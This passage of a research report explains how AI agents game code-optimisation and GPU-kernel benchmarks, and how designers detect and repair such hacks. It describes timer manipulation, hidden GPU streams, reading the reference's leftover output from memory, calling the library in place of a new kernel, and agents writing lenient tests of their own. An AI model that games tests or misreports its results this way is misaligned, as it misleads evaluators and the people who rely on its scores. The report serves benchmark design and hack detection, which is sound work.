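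The obvious fix is to compare every string after the timer stops, which takes little time because the whole output is only about a megabyte. For outputs too large to store, the harness can compare entries at random positions chosen after the submission has finished. The designers should also add empty strings, strings with overlapping patterns and strings with three or more matches, and use a new seed for each evaluation. A new seed also prevents a submission from reusing results it saved to disk during an earlier run of the script.

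This is one test, and each GSO task has several. Another test in the same paper, for a function that adds numbers at chosen positions in an array, compares individual elements as well as their sum, so the quality of the checks varies. There is no evidence that an agent exploited the five-entry comparison. But a reader can find the weakness in a few minutes, and it is in the example the designers chose to publish.

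Requiring outputs to match exactly can reject legitimate optimisations. Many of them add floating-point numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits of the sum, so numerical tests allow small errors. String replacement has a single right answer, so the problem doesn't arise here.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer without a fixed list of questions can easily overlook a weakness like this. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, propose such a list, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They compiled it from their experience of building benchmarks, good practice in 17 widely used agent benchmarks, and faults that other researchers had reported.

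Under the checklist, a benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed at a task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if the harness reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded. The five-entry comparison violates outcome validity because the harness would accept a broken function. An agent that looks up the expert's patch violates task validity because the program really is faster, but the agent didn't need to know how to optimise it. The checklist also covers reporting, including whether designers disclose known flaws and estimate their effect on the scores.

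Several items apply directly to the string test, although Zhu and colleagues meant the ones about input variation to be used in fuzz testing, which runs code on automatically generated inputs.

| Recommendation in the checklist | What a reviewer would find in the string test |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent away from the correct results | The test saves the reference result in a file with a predictable name, so submitted code must not be able to read it |
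| Freeze the environment at release | The test downloads the novel each time it runs |
| Cover edge cases and all relevant kinds of input | Every input is a one-dimensional array of Unicode strings |
| Use inputs that affect the output | The random strings almost never contain a pattern |
| Inspect outliers in trial runs | A runtime too short for reading all the strings would reveal the five-string hack |

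The checklist covers the five-entry comparison only with a general instruction to have someone verify the quality of the tests. Zhu and colleagues also recommend objective measures such as code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. Coverage would not reveal this problem, because the honest function runs in full even though the test checks only five of its results. The checklist has one item on preventing agents from exploiting a continuous quality score but none on protecting the clock or on repeated inputs, so designers of optimisation benchmarks would have to add those themselves.

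Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, with outcome validity in seven and with reporting in all ten. KernelBench's tests varied the values of the inputs but not their shape or memory layout, which inflated the share of programs judged correct by about 31 percentage points. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

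They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, and reduced an overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. One fault became apparent because agents succeeded at one attack in every trial run. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server directly. Some of the same researchers had built CVE-Bench, so the repair is weak evidence about what an outsider with the checklist would find.

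Designers have since begun to assess their own work against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine learning methods. It reports that a pilot study on unmodified research code exposed shortcuts, so the designers hid the test data from the agent and had a separate agent compute the scores with standard code.

### One expert at the end of the pipeline

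GSO's designers reviewed tasks that a pipeline had made from real speedups. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated more of the work in *PERFOPT-Bench*, involving a person only in the last of four stages. Its 12 tasks are C programs that work correctly but contain deliberate inefficiencies.

In the planning stage, a language model expanded the goal of program optimisation into more than 180 task categories. Each category specifies what to optimise, which hardware or software behaviour is involved, how to measure the result, what counts as a pass and how hard the task should be. In the building stage, the model adapted open-source programs and inserted bottlenecks. A separate solver wrote a private optimised version, which showed that the task was feasible and helped to set the required speedup.

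In the calibration stage, a pilot agent attempted each task under the same conditions as the final evaluation. When it succeeded too easily, the task generator made the task harder by adding bottlenecks, enlarging the program, raising the required speedup or tightening the correctness requirements, for example to exact agreement in every digit. This continued until the pilot agent passed about 45% of the time, which left roughly 28 tasks. A senior expert in systems optimisation then selected 12 of them to cover different kinds of work and adjusted the required speedups to realistic levels.

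Calibrating difficulty by pass rate is less reliable when tasks contain shortcuts, because the pass rate doesn't show whether the pilot agent passed by caching or because the task was easy. If the task generator then raises the required speedup from 5× to 20×, legitimate solutions fail first, while a cache that delivers 100× still passes. Tighter correctness requirements might block the shortcut, but requiring every digit to agree can also rule out legitimate optimisations. GSO's designers found their caching problems by reading successful attempts, but Cui and colleagues don't report whether anyone read the pilot agent's.

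Some agents took shortcuts in the first evaluation of the finished benchmark and reported implausibly large speedups. Cui and colleagues discarded the hacked results and reran those agents with stricter task descriptions. Under the new rules, agents must not change the program that runs the benchmark or hard-code its expected results. One rule requires a dictionary lookup to return values that were inserted, rather than values derived from the keys, which suggests that the test values followed a predictable pattern. Cui and colleagues also warn agents that the final evaluation may use a different hidden benchmark and randomised tests. This warning is probably more useful than the prohibitions if the designers act on it, because merely forbidding a hack had no effect on o3 in the RE-Bench course project.

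Only one performance expert reviewed the suspicious cases, so it is impossible to say how often another would have decided differently. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was not exhaustive and that borderline cases remain open to interpretation. Such differences in judgement matter more for optimisation than for most programming tasks because, as Cui and colleagues point out, specialising a program for one workload can be sound engineering in one task and a shortcut in another.

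### What the records say about labour

The published accounts give a designer little help in deciding how many reviewers to hire. Shetty and colleagues do not report how many people curated GSO, how many candidates they examined or rejected, or how often they agreed. They say they recruited no crowdworkers, so the reviewers were presumably members of the team, which has six named authors. Cui and colleagues report that one expert selected from about 28 candidates, but the roughly 16 left out were not necessarily faulty, since the aim was a representative selection.

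OpenAI has published much fuller figures for two benchmarks of software engineering tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In both, an agent fixes a bug or adds a feature, and the program's speed is not measured. The figures therefore indicate how large a serious review is, but not how many shortcuts to expect in an optimisation benchmark.

| Review | Reviewers | Tasks examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
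| GSO, before release (2025) | Not reported | Not reported | 102 kept |
| PERFOPT-Bench, before release (2026) | 1 expert | About 28 | 12 kept |
| SWE-bench Verified, before release (2024) | 93 developers, 3 per task | 1,699 | 68.3% removed |
| SWE-bench Verified, later audit (2026) | At least 6 engineers per task | 138 | 59.4% had material flaws |
| SWE-Bench Pro, later audit (2026) | 5 engineers per flagged task | 286 flagged, of 731 | 249 judged broken |

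OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test prospective reviewers (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Those who passed then rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three reviewers gave a rating of 2 or 3 or flagged another major problem. The 1,699 tasks required 5,097 reviews, about 55 per reviewer.

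Discarding a task on one reviewer's objection catches more flaws but also loses more sound tasks. If each reviewer independently notices half of the flaws and wrongly objects to a tenth of the sound tasks, three reviewers will catch 87.5% of the flawed tasks and discard 27% of the sound ones. OpenAI could use this rule because it had 1,699 candidates for 500 places. A designer with 28 candidates for 12 places could spare far fewer sound tasks and would probably have to repair doubtful ones, which takes longer than discarding them.

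None of these accounts gives the hours or cost of review. Assuming half an hour per review, the 2024 campaign would have taken about 2,500 hours, and three reviews for each of GSO's 102 tasks would take 153 hours. Half an hour is probably too little for a GSO task, because the median expert patch changes 108 lines, compared with six in SWE-bench Verified, and a reviewer also has to consider how an agent could manipulate the timing.

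### What OpenAI's later audits found

In 2026 OpenAI again reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these tasks had material flaws, even though each had passed three reviewers two years earlier. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution might not share. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't specify.

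These flaws are the opposite of shortcuts, because they make the benchmark reject correct work. The audit found this kind of flaw largely because OpenAI chose tasks that agents had failed to solve, and overly strict tests cause such failures. An audit of failures will rarely find tests that are too weak, because agents pass them. To look for shortcuts, designers of optimisation benchmarks also have to review the successes, starting with the largest speedups. The 2024 review had a similar bias, since its two rating scales covered vague descriptions and unfair tests, and reviewers could report easily gamed tests only in a free-text field.

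The 59.4% also applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, not counting any flaws in the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, and noted that a looser criterion would move the figure towards 5%. Part of the gap may therefore come from different criteria for invalid tasks.

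The audit of SWE-Bench Pro did cover weak tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own views before seeing the filter's analysis. In parallel, AI agents investigated the same tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decision on each.

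The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and the agent-assisted review judged 200 to be. Where the agents had assigned a type of flaw, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. OpenAI gives no figure for agreement among the five engineers. The largest difference concerned tests that check too little of the requested behaviour, the flaw closest to a shortcut. The engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, or about 30. The automated review may therefore be least reliable on the kind of flaw that matters most for gaming, although the engineers may also have been too severe. The engineers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit can't measure how many flaws the filter missed.

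### Why a review goes out of date

Trial runs can only expose the shortcuts that the trial models take. If a model uses a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at a task, twenty trial runs will miss it 82% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, designers would need about 300 runs per task, or more than 30,000 for a benchmark with 102 tasks. If a later model uses the same shortcut in 20% of its attempts, the shortcut will affect one in five of that model's scores on the task, even though neither the task nor the harness has changed.

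Designers remove the shortcuts that models find in a trial, so those left in the benchmark are mostly ones these models are bad at finding. If the same models find none in a second trial, that is weak evidence that a model that reads the harness more carefully or writes more complicated code would also find none.

Reviewers can also miss a weak test when the models they try are weak, because the patches fail for other reasons. When GSO came out in May 2025, the best model that Shetty and colleagues tested matched the expert on fewer than 5% of tasks. Only 45% of o4-mini's patches passed the correctness tests, regardless of speed. A reviewer cannot learn from a patch that crashes the program whether the tests would catch a subtler error. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) reported that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO were hacks that the correctness tests did not catch.

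A benchmark can also become easier to game without any new trick, because later models may have seen the answers in training. Shetty and colleagues argued that low scores made this unlikely for the models of the time, but that argument weakens as scores rise. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the task description. Reviewers in 2024 could not have found this by reading the task, because the problem lay in the training of a model that did not yet exist.

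Better models also make reviewers more effective. OpenAI reports that current models can inspect tests, patches and records of agents' attempts at a depth that was previously too expensive, and some designers now use agents to attack their own benchmarks before release. Higher scores also help because they leave fewer failures to explain. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all unsolvable, they would have made up about a quarter of GPT-4o's failures in 2024, when it scored 33.2%, and 86% of failures by early 2026, when the best models had reached 80.9%. A reviewer who picked one of those later failures at random would probably find a broken task. Higher scores don't make shortcuts easier to find in this way, because a hacked task counts as a success.

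## Case reports from GPU kernel benchmarks

Some of the best-documented hacks come from benchmarks in which language models write code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. Faster GPU code lowers computing costs, so companies, researchers and hobbyists compete to produce it. Several teams have published the hacks they found, often with the code and the fix.

### How KernelBench times and checks a kernel

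A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads execute at the same time, each on its own share of the data. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each thread can compute one entry of the result. The main program runs on the CPU. It copies the data into the GPU's memory and launches the kernel by adding it to the GPU's queue of work.

A kernel launch is asynchronous, so the main program carries on without waiting for the kernel to finish. A harness that reads the clock, launches a kernel and reads the clock again measures only the few microseconds it takes to queue the kernel. To time the kernel's execution, the harness has to wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock the second time.

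Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, in which submitted code could overwrite the timer, has 250 main tasks: 100 single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task includes a short reference program, written in the machine learning library PyTorch, that provides the baseline runtime and the correct outputs. The model has to replace the program's operations with its own kernels. The harness runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and accepts the new one if the outputs agree within a tolerance, originally 0.01. All five sets have the same shape (the same number of rows and columns). The lab chose this deliberately because it wanted models to produce specialised kernels with little effort, and a kernel tuned to one shape is often faster than a general one.

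*KernelBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that fewer than 15% of the generated kernels ran faster than PyTorch. But *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reported that a year later most frontier models could pass most of the tasks, and that interest had moved from whether models can write kernels to how fast the kernels are.

### Calling the library instead of the new kernel

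The easiest way to match PyTorch's output is to call PyTorch. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks to train a model to write kernels, and they show three versions of this hack. In one, the model copied the PyTorch reference into its answer. In another, it wrapped a faulty kernel in an error handler that called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed. In the third, it submitted a subclass that inherited all of the reference's behaviour and added nothing. Stronger models were subtler, and on tasks with several operations they wrote a kernel for the quick steps but left the slow one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark, adds the case of a model that writes a real kernel and never calls it.

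Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's neural network functions or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass", which the hacks relied on. This filter takes little compute, but it also rejects legitimate programs that use those keywords, and a model may be able to reach the same library code another way. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a more careful check that analyses the program's structure. It rejects submissions that contain no kernel, hand all their operations to a library, alter the timing functions or change their inputs.

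Reading the code cannot show how much of the work a new kernel does when the program runs. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measured this by recording which code used the GPU's time. Models had to write kernels in a specialised language called FlyDSL. Kimi-K2.6 produced correct results for 23 operations, but FlyDSL code took more than half of the GPU time on only 10. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the figures were 18 and 6. For Opus 4.7 they were 24 and 26, and some of the 26 did not fully pass. Judged on correctness alone, Kimi-K2.6 and Opus 4.7 would have looked almost equally good at writing FlyDSL.

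This hack defeats a test of whether a model can write kernels, but it doesn't harm a user who only wants a fast program, since the manufacturer's library is often the best choice. *Dr. Kernel*, which also trains a model to write kernels, separates reward hacking from "lazy optimization", in which a model settles for trivially correct code with no meaningful speedup. It uses rewards based on runtime profiling to discourage lazy optimization.

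### Returning the reference's own output

When a GPU array is freed, PyTorch keeps its memory in a pool for reuse without erasing the old values. If the harness has just run the PyTorch reference and freed its output, a submission that allocates an uninitialised array of the same size may well get the memory that holds the right answer. A kernel that writes nothing, or only part of the output, then passes the correctness test.

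Baronio and colleagues found that submissions to KernelBench could pick up the reference's answer from memory because the harness ran the reference immediately before the submission. They reversed the order so that the submission runs before the correct answer exists. The harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* instead keeps the reference output allocated until the comparison is over, so the submission cannot be given that memory. Both fixes also need new inputs for each round of checking, because the answer from an earlier round may still be in memory.

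### Moving work out of the timer's view

A stream is a queue of GPU work. The GPU runs the work within a stream in order, but separate streams can proceed independently. If the harness times only the default stream and the submission launches its kernel on another, the timer stops almost at once because the default stream is empty. The kernel can still finish before the correctness test reads its output, so the submission can pass the test with a recorded runtime that is too short.

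The fix is to wait for every GPU stream to finish before stopping the clock. Martínez and Sorensen report that the developers of CUDA-L1, another model trained on KernelBench, did this after extra streams had produced artificial speedups. The developers also required submissions to compute their outputs in full before the clock stopped, because a Python object can postpone a calculation until its result is read. In a benchmark, that may not happen until the correctness test, which runs after the timing.

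Agents can also exploit the repeated timing loop, as in the median example. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels by how close they come to the limits of the hardware, reports agents that did this to get artificially low runtimes. Its harness copies the inputs between runs and clears 256 megabytes of the GPU's cache before each timed run, so that no run benefits from data the previous one left there. It also checks for hidden streams and runs submissions in a separate process. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers Huawei's Ascend processors, has similar defences but publishes only their principles, not the details of what triggers them. This makes the checks harder for agents to evade, but also harder for outsiders to assess.

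### Sakana's claims and the tasks that needed almost no work

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside programmers reran some of the published kernels and could not reproduce the gains. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited weaknesses in the tasks and had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The project's web address now shows only the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the paper on the system's successor.

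In that paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on the 200 KernelBench tasks that consist of a single operation or a short sequence of operations. The average speedup was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when they excluded tasks they considered contaminated. The paper shows two of the kernels that contributed to this difference, and both return correct results.

One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix and does an ordinary matrix multiplication, mostly by zero. Multiplying each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry gives the same result with far less work, and a kernel that did this was 51 times faster. Lange and colleagues list it as an exploit of an inefficient baseline. Scaling Intelligence Lab had included the same trick among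 the interesting kernels in its original announcement, when it gave a speedup of more than 12×. The trick is a sound optimisation of a badly written program, but it requires elementary algebra rather than skill with GPUs.

The other task runs a convolution, averages the result and applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ into positive fractions that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

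The averaging leaves only one number in each list, so softmax always returns 1 and the final output is the same for every input. The generated kernel wrote this constant and was 124 times faster. Its code still contains the convolution, but nothing uses the result, so the compiler can delete it. The fault is in the task, and no correctness test can reject the kernel because its output is right for every input.

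If the 3.13× is an arithmetic mean over 200 tasks and includes these two results, they alone account for 0.87 of it. Lange and colleagues' published list excludes 88 of the 200 tasks, about 60 of them only because a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified the baseline as inefficient. The 1.49× therefore depends heavily on that model's classifications. The other criteria are numerical and exclude, for example, tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01 or hardly change when the inputs do.

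METR had earlier applied similar filters to KernelBench and removed 43 tasks. Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired the tasks it could and replaced the rest. In version 0.1 it reordered sequences such as an average followed by softmax, and kept some wasteful operations because real programs contain them. It also enlarged the inputs, because dozens of tasks had taken only microseconds and the time taken to launch the kernel hid differences in the kernel's own speed. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

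Lange and colleagues' replacement, robust-kbench, takes its tasks from common workloads such as image recognition networks and the Llama language model. It tests each kernel on several input shapes and starting values, and it includes calculations used in both training and running a network. The best speedups on these tasks were about 2.5×.

Varied correctness tests did not stop kernels from overfitting to the shape they were timed on. The system optimised runtime for one shape at a time, and some of the simpler kernels lost part of their speed advantage when the researchers timed them on other shapes. Kernels for a more complex image recognition task kept theirs. To reward general speedups, a benchmark has to vary the shapes used for timing as well as those used for correctness tests.

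### How training reinforces a hack

In Kevin's training, a hack could become a habit. Baronio and colleagues gave an incorrect kernel a reward of zero and a correct one

0.3 + T/K,

where T is PyTorch's runtime and K is the kernel's. A copy of the PyTorch reference runs at PyTorch's speed and earns 1.3. An honest kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch earns 0.8. Copying was therefore the better choice for a model that could not yet beat PyTorch, and the small models in the early experiments copied often.

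The training method made this worse. In the simplest version, the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average, in proportion to how many standard deviations above it they are. If 15 attempts fail and one hack succeeds, the hack is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, whatever its reward. Training therefore strengthens the copy worth 1.3 as much as it would have strengthened a brilliant kernel in its place. Once several honest attempts succeed, the hack is no longer so far above the average. This is why Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable starting model, as well as filtering the answers.

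With the filters in place, the final model's best kernels averaged 1.10× PyTorch's speed on 100 tasks it had not trained on. This average uses the best result from 16 series of attempts at each task, with a task scored as zero if it had no correct kernel.

*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports much larger gains, averaging 3.12× over all 250 KernelBench tasks with peaks of 120×. The median is only 1.42×, so a minority of very large speedups accounts for much of the average. According to Martínez and Sorensen, its developers controlled streams, compared outputs on 1,000 random inputs and rechecked suspicious speedups. These are strong checks against false runtimes and broken kernels, but they would not remove gains from tasks like the constant softmax, where a kernel can take the shortcut and still be correct for every input.

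### Wafer's 104× speedup

In January 2026 an agent run by Wafer produced a kernel for AMD's MI300X chip that combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random entries to zero during training) and softmax. The harness measured a speedup of 104.89× and accepted the output, which Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) explains was garbage.

Each group of threads on a GPU shares a small, fast block of memory, 65,536 bytes on this chip. The agent's main array filled it exactly, and two small arrays for intermediate results brought the total to 65,792 bytes. AMD's software should have refused to launch the kernel, but the version in use launched it without an error. The two small arrays ended up in memory the kernel had never initialised, and the run returned after 0.020 milliseconds.

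The correctness test allowed an absolute error of 0.001. Softmax over 16,384 entries produces values that average 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, so almost any output of small numbers passes. Wafer's team noticed the problem only because the speedup looked wrong. When they retested the kernel by hand with all their existing defences, it passed again.

Those defences already ran each kernel several times to look for hidden streams, but they compared only the runtimes and discarded the outputs. Wafer now also requires the outputs to be identical to the last bit when the input and random seed are the same. Uninitialised memory changes between runs, so garbage output read from it fails this check. A newer version of AMD's software also does not launch the kernel.

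The determinism check would not catch a kernel that always returns zeros, because its wrong output never changes. It can also reject legitimate kernels, because many fast ones let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the last digits can then differ between correct runs.

Wafer calls the case reward hacking, but nothing in its account suggests that the agent overran the memory limit on purpose. It looks more like a bug that happened to score well, though a benchmark has to reject the kernel in either case.

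### Weak correctness checks after the repairs

Martínez and Sorensen tested version 0.1 of KernelBench, with its enlarged inputs, and found that its softmax task accepts an output of all zeros. The input is a matrix of 4,096 rows, each containing 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. Every exponential lies between 1 and e, so each row's exponentials add up to at least 393,216, and no correct output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007, which is well below the tolerance of 0.0001. Larger arrays make timing more reliable, but here they weaken the correctness test, because each row's outputs add up to 1 and so are smaller in longer rows.

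The benchmark also accepted kernels with ordinary bugs. One skipped half of the output positions, another stored every value one place too far to the right, and a third lacked a barrier that makes threads wait for each other's results. On a smaller matrix, the first two produced errors of more than 0.0006, which the same tolerance would reject.

Tightening the tolerance would reject more correct programs. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication for a task that adds about a million products per output, and it failed with a maximum difference of 53.5. The kernel computed the right function but added the products in a different order from PyTorch and accumulated different rounding errors. A summation method that compensates for rounding reduced the difference to about 0.03. Five generated kernels for other matrix multiplications failed because their language rounds the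 inputs to fewer digits by default, and all five passed at full precision. A suitable tolerance therefore depends on the operation, the size of the outputs and the precision that users need.

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether more varied inputs help catch faulty kernels. The test set contained 15 correct kernels and nine with planted bugs of a kind that language models make. All nine faulty kernels passed a check on a single input shape. A check with 30 random cases per kernel and number format caught all nine and accepted all 15 correct ones. On an extended set with ten faulty kernels, the verdicts were the same across five types of GPU.

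One of the bugs shows why the choice of test shapes matters. A softmax kernel typically processes a row in fixed-size blocks. If the row doesn't fill the last block, the kernel has to put minus infinity in the unused places so that their exponentials are zero. The faulty kernel put in zeros, each of which added exp(0) = 1 to the total. It passed all ten tests on regular shapes, such as rows of 256 numbers that fill their blocks exactly, but failed six of ten on awkward ones, such as rows of three.

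Some of Sarkar's other results are less convincing as criticism of KernelBench. One faulty kernel omits a factor of 0.5 from the GELU function, so it returns twice the correct value, about 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 would reject this kernel on ordinary inputs, so the single-shape check in the experiment must have been looser. Sarkar also planted the bugs rather than collecting them from models' output, and says the result does not measure any model's bug rate.

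Martínez and Sorensen doubt that any amount of testing is enough, because a kernel could behave correctly except when the input contains one hidden value. They propose that models supply mathematical proofs with their kernels. Using Kuiper, a programming framework that checks such proofs automatically, they and their coding agents produced verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. The proofs guarantee the exact floating-point result for 14 of these kernels, while the rest show that the algebra is right but don't limit the rounding error.

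A proof guarantees only the statement it proves, and an agent can write a statement too weak to capture the task. The agents in this project also repeatedly submitted programs that called PyTorch or bypassed the verified kernel, and wrote their own test scripts with lenient tolerances, until the researchers banned these methods and required KernelBench's original test. People reviewed every accepted solution. A proof of correctness also does not cover speed. The constant kernel from the Sakana study could have a valid proof, and most of the verified kernels were slower than they could have been.

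### Comparing runtimes with hardware limits

Designers can turn Wafer's suspicion about its 104× into a routine check. As in the median example, a program cannot run faster than the hardware can move its data. Nor can it run faster than the chip can do the arithmetic, so the minimum runtime is the larger of two times:

minimum runtime = max(operations / peak rate, bytes moved / peak memory speed).

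Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum possible runtime for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The arithmetic sets the higher minimum, so any measured runtime below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong.

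Wafer's kernel had to do about 69 billion multiplications and additions. At the chip's peak speed, which AMD lists as roughly 163 trillion 32-bit operations per second, this takes at least 0.42 milliseconds. That is about 20 times longer than the kernel ran, so it cannot have carried out the multiplication that appears in its code. Wafer's post puts the implied speed at roughly 1,000 times the peak, which is too high, but the conclusion is the same.

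The limit catches only extreme claims. The reported speedup implies that PyTorch took about 2.1 milliseconds, so the largest possible speedup was about 5×. A broken kernel that appeared to run four times faster would have passed. A slower baseline generally leaves room for larger false speedups.

The softmax task shows how this works for smaller hacks. A correct kernel has to read 6.4 gigabytes and write another 6.4, which takes an H100 at least 3.8 milliseconds. The faulty versions move less data, but they may still take longer than that because few programs reach the chip's full memory speed.

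| Softmax kernel | Data moved | Fastest possible time | When it would break the 3.8 ms limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.9 GB | 3.8 ms | Never |
| Every value one place to the right | 12.9 GB | 3.8 ms | Never |
| Half of the outputs skipped | 9.7 GB | 2.9 ms | Above 75% of peak memory speed |
| Zeros only | 6.4 GB | 1.9 ms | Above 50% of peak memory speed |

An agent that knew about the check could also add a delay to stay just above the minimum runtime. If that minimum is set too high, the check rejects correct kernels. For the diagonal matrix task, a minimum based on the operations in the PyTorch reference would be 0.138 milliseconds, the same as for any other matrix product of that size. But a kernel that multiplies each row by one number only has to read and write one matrix, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds. The designer therefore has to estimate the least work that any correct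 method needs, and assume the lowest numerical precision that the rules allow.

Hardware limits have nevertheless become a standard defence. A table in *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists the anti-cheating measures of several kernel-writing systems. For a joint project by Cursor and NVIDIA, it lists SOL-ExecBench's rule that invalidates any result faster than the hardware allows.

### KernelGuard in open competitions

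*KernelBot* hosts public GPU programming competitions for people and coding agents. Entrants can study the public evaluation code for weaknesses, and they found ways to manipulate the timer and obtain physically impossible scores. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues built KernelGuard in response, and describe it in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*. It combines expert-written rules for recognising known hacks in the code, cautious checks against hardware limits, and a language model judge that can use tools to investigate a submission. When the judge flags a new hack with high confidence, KernelGuard gains a rule for it, which is cheaper to run and easier for people to inspect than another call to the judge.

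Over 32 days and three competitions on AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard was introduced. Entrants may have given up on hacks that no longer worked, but the measured rate would also fall if they found hacks that KernelGuard doesn't recognise. The comparison has no control group, and submissions late in a competition may differ from early ones for other reasons.

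The published abstract gives no rate of false alarms or misses. If the 152 are the submissions flagged by *KernelGuard*, the rule-based detector, then false alarms affected at most 0.37% of entries in the second period, but the figures put no such limit on misses. The public version of KernelGuard has a default setting and a stricter one, meant for review, that catches more hacks. A stricter setting would normally raise more false alarms too, which matters in a competition where a flag can disqualify an honest entrant. Anyone can install the detector, so entrants can test a hack against its rules before submitting it, but they can't do the same with the language model judge.

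The KernelGuard figures are unusual in having a denominator. Baronio and colleagues describe reward hacking in their early models as frequent but give no count, and the KernelBench and SOL-ExecBench accounts list types of hack without saying how many submissions used them. Lange and colleagues excluded 88 tasks that looked exploitable to them, but that count doesn't show how often a model exploited one. Reports of single cases are also skewed towards spectacular hacks. Wafer investigated a 104× speedup because it looked impossible, but a false 1.3× speedup would probably have gone into the average unnoticed.

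Even the competition rate is hard to apply to other benchmarks. The entrants were trying to win and could read the evaluation code, whereas an agent in an ordinary benchmark may have neither that incentive nor that access. The rate also counts submissions rather than entrants, and an agent can submit many versions of the same program. Fifty entrants who each submitted one exploit about 100 times would account for all 4,889 hacks in the first period.

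## Inspecting what agents submitted

To measure how often agents hack, benchmark designers have to inspect every submission, including those with unremarkable speedups. They usually have a language model judge the submissions first, then check some of its verdicts by hand.

### GSO's HackDetector

Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe a judge of this kind, HackDetector, which they introduced after seeing a growing number of hacks on GSO. For each patch, the system assembles a case file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short rubric that distinguishes improvements from gaming. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, reads the file several times independently and gives a verdict with reasons each time. The majority verdict becomes the label, and the share of votes for it is the confidence score,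 so a four-to-one vote scores 0.8.

Voting reduces mistakes that vary from one reading to the next. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But repeated readings by the same model are not fully independent. If GPT-5 lacks the information that some deleted code supports a rarely used feature, it will probably overlook the deletion every time, producing a unanimous but wrong vote.

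Shetty and Jain tuned the detector and its rubrics by manually checking hundreds of detected hacks. This exposes false alarms but not misses, because reviewers never see the hacks that the detector overlooks. They give no error rate for either kind of mistake. In December 2025 Shetty and colleagues released GSO's evaluation logs and agents' transcripts, so outsiders can check the verdicts.

### Three hack rates from the same attempts

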